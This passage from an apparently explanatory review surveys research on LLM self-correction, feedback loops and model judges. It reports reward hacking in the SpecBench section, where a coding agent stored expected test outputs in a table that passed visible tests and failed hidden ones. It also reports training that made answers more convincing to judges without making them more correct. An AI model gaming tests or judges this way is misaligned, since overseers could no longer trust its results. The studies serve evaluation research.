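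*RefineBench* doesn't record self-ratings, so it can't show whether feedback reduced self-bias. The closest thing to a self-rating is a model's decision to stop revising, which models without feedback made around the third or fourth turn on average. Even the best model's answers passed less than a third of the time, so models must often have stopped with criteria still unmet.

GPT-4.1 scored every answer, and its scores determined the feedback. When it wrongly failed an answer on a criterion, the model received feedback and could try again, but a wrong pass produced no feedback. A pass rate of 98.4% therefore means that GPT-4.1 found few remaining faults. Experts with doctorates approved 96.1% of a sample of 854 criteria, which supports the checklists but not GPT-4.1's verdicts on the answers. An independent grader for the final answers would have shown how much of the gain was real. That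 grader would probably have confirmed most of the gain, since a rise of 80 points is too large for a few lenient verdicts to explain.

### Good feedback that models fail to use

Models sometimes fail to correct an answer even when the feedback is accurate. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested five Llama and Claude models on nine tasks with known answers. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini used the correct answer, and the full solution if there was one, to explain the mistake. A filter removed the correct answer from the feedback. The tested model then tried again, up to ten times, and could see all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them.

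Detailed feedback helped a lot. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, Llama-4-Maverick solved 73.3% within ten attempts when it got detailed feedback, compared with 46.6% when it learned only that its answer was wrong. But most of the improvement came in the first two to four attempts, and every model levelled off below its target, which Jiang and colleagues define as the accuracy it would reach if it used all the feedback it got. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 points short on AIME, and no model got above 20% on multiplication with unfamiliar rules.

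Accuracy in this experiment could not fall, because the loop stopped as soon as an answer was right. Huang and colleagues had criticised earlier studies for giving models the same advantage, but the models here fell short even with it.

To find out why two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved some problems despite feedback, Jiang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the failures, and checked a sample by hand. In 63% to 100% of these failures, depending on the task and model version, the feedback was clear and accurate but the model didn't follow it. In most of the others, the feedback was faulty.

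This resistance is easy to see in the multiple-choice tests, where a model with ten attempts at a four-option question can find the answer by eliminating the options it has tried. Instead, the models often kept choosing the same one or two options after learning that they were wrong.

That looks like a model overrating its own answer. Jiang and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the average probability it had assigned to the words of its first answer, and found that this did not predict whether the model would later correct itself. But this probability is not a self-rating. A model can assign high probability to the words of a solution and still give the solution a low grade, so the result doesn't rule out inflated self-assessment as a cause.

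To force two Llama 4 models to try something new, Jiang and colleagues had them write 25 answers in each round and discarded any that repeated an earlier mistake. This raised accuracy on every type of task, but it still fell short of the target.

This result probably differs from the near-perfect scores on *RefineBench* because the feedback there revealed more of the answer. A failed criterion often states something the answer should contain, so the model can just add it, but a model that learns where its calculation went wrong still has to do the calculation.

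### Looking things up

A model without access to the answer can still consult outside sources. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared correction methods that use only the model's own knowledge with ones that use web searches or other tools. They report gains from both on their benchmark, CorrectBench, which seems to contradict *RefineBench*. The table shows accuracy averaged over several models, with about 100 questions in each set. In the Reflexion method, a model writes a reflection on its failed attempt before trying again.

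| Questions | Plain prompt | Self-Refine | Reflexion without tools | Reflexion with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.6% | 40.7% | 19.3% | 26.9% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 75.1% | 81.8% | 65.0% | 81.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 91.7% | 67.6% | 89.9% |
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 80.8% | 85.5% | 69.5% | 88.0% |

The two Reflexion columns give the most direct comparison of results with and without outside help. Tools raised its accuracy by 8 to 22 points, and without them it did worse than a plain prompt on three of the four sets. But Self-Refine used no tools and beat the plain prompt on all four.

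Tie and colleagues' results differ from those of *RefineBench* partly because the baselines differ. *RefineBench* compares a model's fifth answer with its first in the same procedure, so any gain must come from revising. Tie and colleagues compare a whole method's result with the answer to a separate plain prompt, so a better prompt can also produce a gain. Huang and colleagues raised the same objection to the word-coverage task.

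The largest gain, on GPQA, looks particularly doubtful. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing should score about 25%, yet the plain prompt scored 18.6%, and step-by-step reasoning alone didn't help (16.5%). If the options were included, many answers must have been marked wrong for reasons such as their format, and a second look may have fixed the format without improving the scientific content.

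The two benchmarks also score corrections differently. An answer in CorrectBench is usually right or wrong as a whole, so one successful correction earns full credit. In RefineBench, an answer that failed three criteria still counts as a failure if the revision fixes only two of them.

CorrectBench's more useful evidence is about how often correction does harm. Tie and colleagues collected right and wrong answers from different models and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet review them with two methods. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions to check an answer and then answers them itself, while in RARR it searches for outside evidence.

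| Method | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Verification | 40.8% | 7.5% |
| RARR | 47.1% | 4.5% |

These rates determine when correction is worthwhile. If a model starts with accuracy *p*, corrects a share *C* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *M* of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

(1 − *p*)·*C* − *p*·*M*

The change is positive as long as *p* is below *C*/(*C* + *M*), which is about 84% for Chain-of-Verification and 91% for RARR at the rates in the table. A model that was already 88% accurate would therefore become less accurate by checking itself with Chain-of-Verification, but more accurate by looking things up with RARR. The real limits will vary, because a model may review its own answers less well than this mixed set, and a more accurate model's mistakes are probably harder to correct. The calculation fits Tie and colleagues'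 finding that DeepSeek-V3, which was already highly accurate, gained almost nothing from either kind of correction.

### Running the code

Programmers can often test a model's code automatically, without knowing what a correct program looks like. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) gave four models from 2024 and 2025 the 32 LeetCode problems that the models had failed most often. After each failed attempt, the model saw either the error message or a test case its program got wrong, with the expected output. It had up to ten attempts.

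All four models solved many more problems this way. DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the 32 problems on its first attempt, but 68.8% of them within ten attempts under the settings the study adopted. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, kept improving over the rounds, while the other two usually levelled off after one or two rounds.

Success depended on the kind of error. Zhang and Kothari counted an error as fixed if the next version passed more test cases.

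| Error | Fixed in Python | Fixed in Java |
|---|---|---|
| Program did not compile | none occurred | 15 of 17 |
| Program crashed | 24 of 29 | 4 of 17 |
| Wrong output | 192 of 572 | 215 of 612 |
| Too slow | 22 of 118 | 24 of 112 |

The models can usually fix a program when the error message names the faulty line, although they couldn't fix most of the crashes in Java. About 95% of the failures were wrong outputs or slow programs, and the models fixed only about a third of the wrong outputs and a fifth of the slow programs. A message that a program is too slow doesn't include any clue to a faster method.

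Some of this success would have happened without feedback. Zhang and Kothari chose problems that the models had failed, and a new attempt will sometimes succeed by luck. The refinement loop also used settings that make a model's output more varied, which raises the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A comparison with ten independent attempts at the same settings would have shown how much the feedback added.

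The same tests supplied the feedback and decided when a program was correct. LeetCode runs several hundred tests per problem, so a program can't easily pass by accident. With weaker tests, though, a model's program can pass without solving the problem.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on larger projects. Coding agents built 30 systems from written specifications, from a small file parser to an operating system. The agents could see and run tests of individual features. Hidden tests used the same features in combination, and a program that met the specification would pass both sets. The measure is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. This difference has the same form as self-bias, with the visible tests in place of the self-rating.

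Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but pass rates on the hidden tests varied widely. In one run, the agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer.

| Version | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working compiler of about 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| A table of 2,900 lines that stored the expected outputs | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

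The working compiler came before the table. The search procedure around the agent selected whichever version scored highest on the visible tests, so it selected the table over the compiler. The acceptance rule in self-refinement could fail in the same way, but here the error came from relying on an objective test and didn't require a model to overrate its own work.

Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces did not work together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count any gap between the two scores as reward hacking. This is a broad use of the term, because an agent that isn't trying to game the tests can also write code with bugs that appear only when features interact.

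Further rounds did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. Zhao and colleagues had mixed results when they added visible tests that combined features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. The 90th-percentile gap also grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program length.

### A second model as critic

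Most writing can't be tested by running it, and users usually don't have a reference answer, so a second model is the easiest source of feedback. Its criticism helps only if the first model can use it. In *FinLFQA* (2025), a test of long answers to financial questions, feedback from Llama-3.3-70B improved the answers of a 3-billion-parameter model but not those of a 1-billion-parameter model. Self-feedback lowered quality for every model tested.

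Training a model to check answers brings modest gains. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes a verifier that compares two candidate answers and explains its judgment. Another model then uses that judgment to write a final answer. In eight comparisons on mathematics and programming, the change in accuracy ranged from −1 to +6 points.

Neither result shows whether a second model's ratings stay accurate when text is repeatedly revised to raise them. A model that rates accurately at first may later give higher ratings to text that hasn't really improved, as GPT-4 did with its own translations. In the essay loop, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 gave ratings that stayed close to the human scores, but the essays weren't being revised to raise that copy's ratings.

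*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B. The model answered school mathematics problems from GSM8K, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. The experiment shows what happens when a process optimizes hard for a judge's approval, though it used training rather than self-refinement.

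After two cycles, the judge's pass rate had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. The gap grew from about 0.51 to 0.74, close to the maximum of about 0.8 possible at that accuracy. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the gap did not grow and accuracy rose by 3 points, so the judge had caused the gap to grow.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by using an answer format that left Qwen3-4B little room to reason, so that the judge would have many wrong answers to assess. With full reasoning, accuracy was about 84% on a related set of problems and the gap was 0.09. The result also depends on chance. In a repetition with Gemma-3-12B, the judge's pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

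### Panels of judges

Zhou had the trained model's wrong answers graded by models that had played no part in the training. These models also accepted the wrong answers, so the trained model had not merely learned to exploit the quirks of one judge.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
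| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

After the training, every judge accepted more of the wrong answers, including judges from other model families and a larger model from the same family. The panel was hardly stricter than Llama alone, although it required all three models to agree. These results come from the most favourable of three runs. On average, the panel accepted 65% of the wrong answers after training.

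Requiring several judges to agree helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose half of all wrong answers look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the convincing ones and 10% of the others, so each accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept 12.5% of wrong answers. But all three accept 73% of the convincing answers and almost none of the others, so the panel accepts about 36.5% of wrong answers. A process that made every wrong answer convincing would raise that to 73%.

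Zhou's judges shared mistakes in this way, though less strongly. All three accepted the same 581 wrong answers, compared with the roughly 497 expected if their mistakes had been unrelated.

When the panel was used as the training target, the share of wrong answers that the whole panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A larger judge outside the panel was also fooled more often, and accuracy did not change. A panel is therefore safer for checking the outcome of a loop than for steering it, though even as a check it missed more than half of the errors here.

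### Answering before judging

Changing the order of the judge's task worked. Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject the answer if it was uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the given one, and to accept only if the two matched. This reduced the rate to 1.2%, or about one of the roughly 90 wrong answers in the 128-question test.

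The judge could see the other answer in both cases. Telling the judge to solve the problem evidently did not stop that answer from influencing it, but making it commit to an answer in writing did. A judge that reaches its answer independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems when it worked alone, so the limit was 7%. When Zhou hid the other answer on the full set of 1,319 questions, the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

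This method has the judge solve each problem too. It suits Zhou's experiment unusually well because the same model got 20% of the problems right as an author with little room to reason and 93% right as a judge. In ordinary self-refinement, the author can reason as fully as the judge, so a model that misunderstood a problem while drafting is likely to misunderstand it again while judging. The two answers would then match, making the judge's approval of the mistake seem better justified than before.

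### Choosing the judge's favourite

Zhou also tested judges without any training, by having a judge choose among several finished programs. This setup is closer to the acceptance rule, although the programs were independent attempts rather than revisions. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and hidden tests determined which ones worked.

When the model chose among its own programs, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate grew from 0.20 with one program to 0.59 with 16. The share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. The same effect of selection appeared in the earlier experiment with independent Yoruba translations.

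A larger judge from the same family, Qwen3-8B, reduced the gap with 16 programs to 0.38. Having a judge write its own solution first helps only if the judge can do the task. This reduced the gap further for Qwen3-8B, to 0.23, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for Qwen3-1.7B, because most of the smaller model's own solutions were wrong.

Some outside judges' ratings depended more on the wording of the prompt than on the programs. Llama-3.1-8B judged the same 16 programs per problem under two sets of instructions. The share it passed was 0.11 below the true pass rate with strict instructions and 0.72 above it with more lenient ones. A user without the hidden tests could not have told which prompt was more accurate.

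Having the judge answer first also works only when answers can be compared exactly. Two good translations of a sentence may share few words, so a judge that wrote its own translation of the Yoruba sentence would still have to decide whether GPT-4's version meant the same. For open-ended work, Zhou suggests having judges commit to a list of criteria or a set of tests before they see it, but leaves this for future research.
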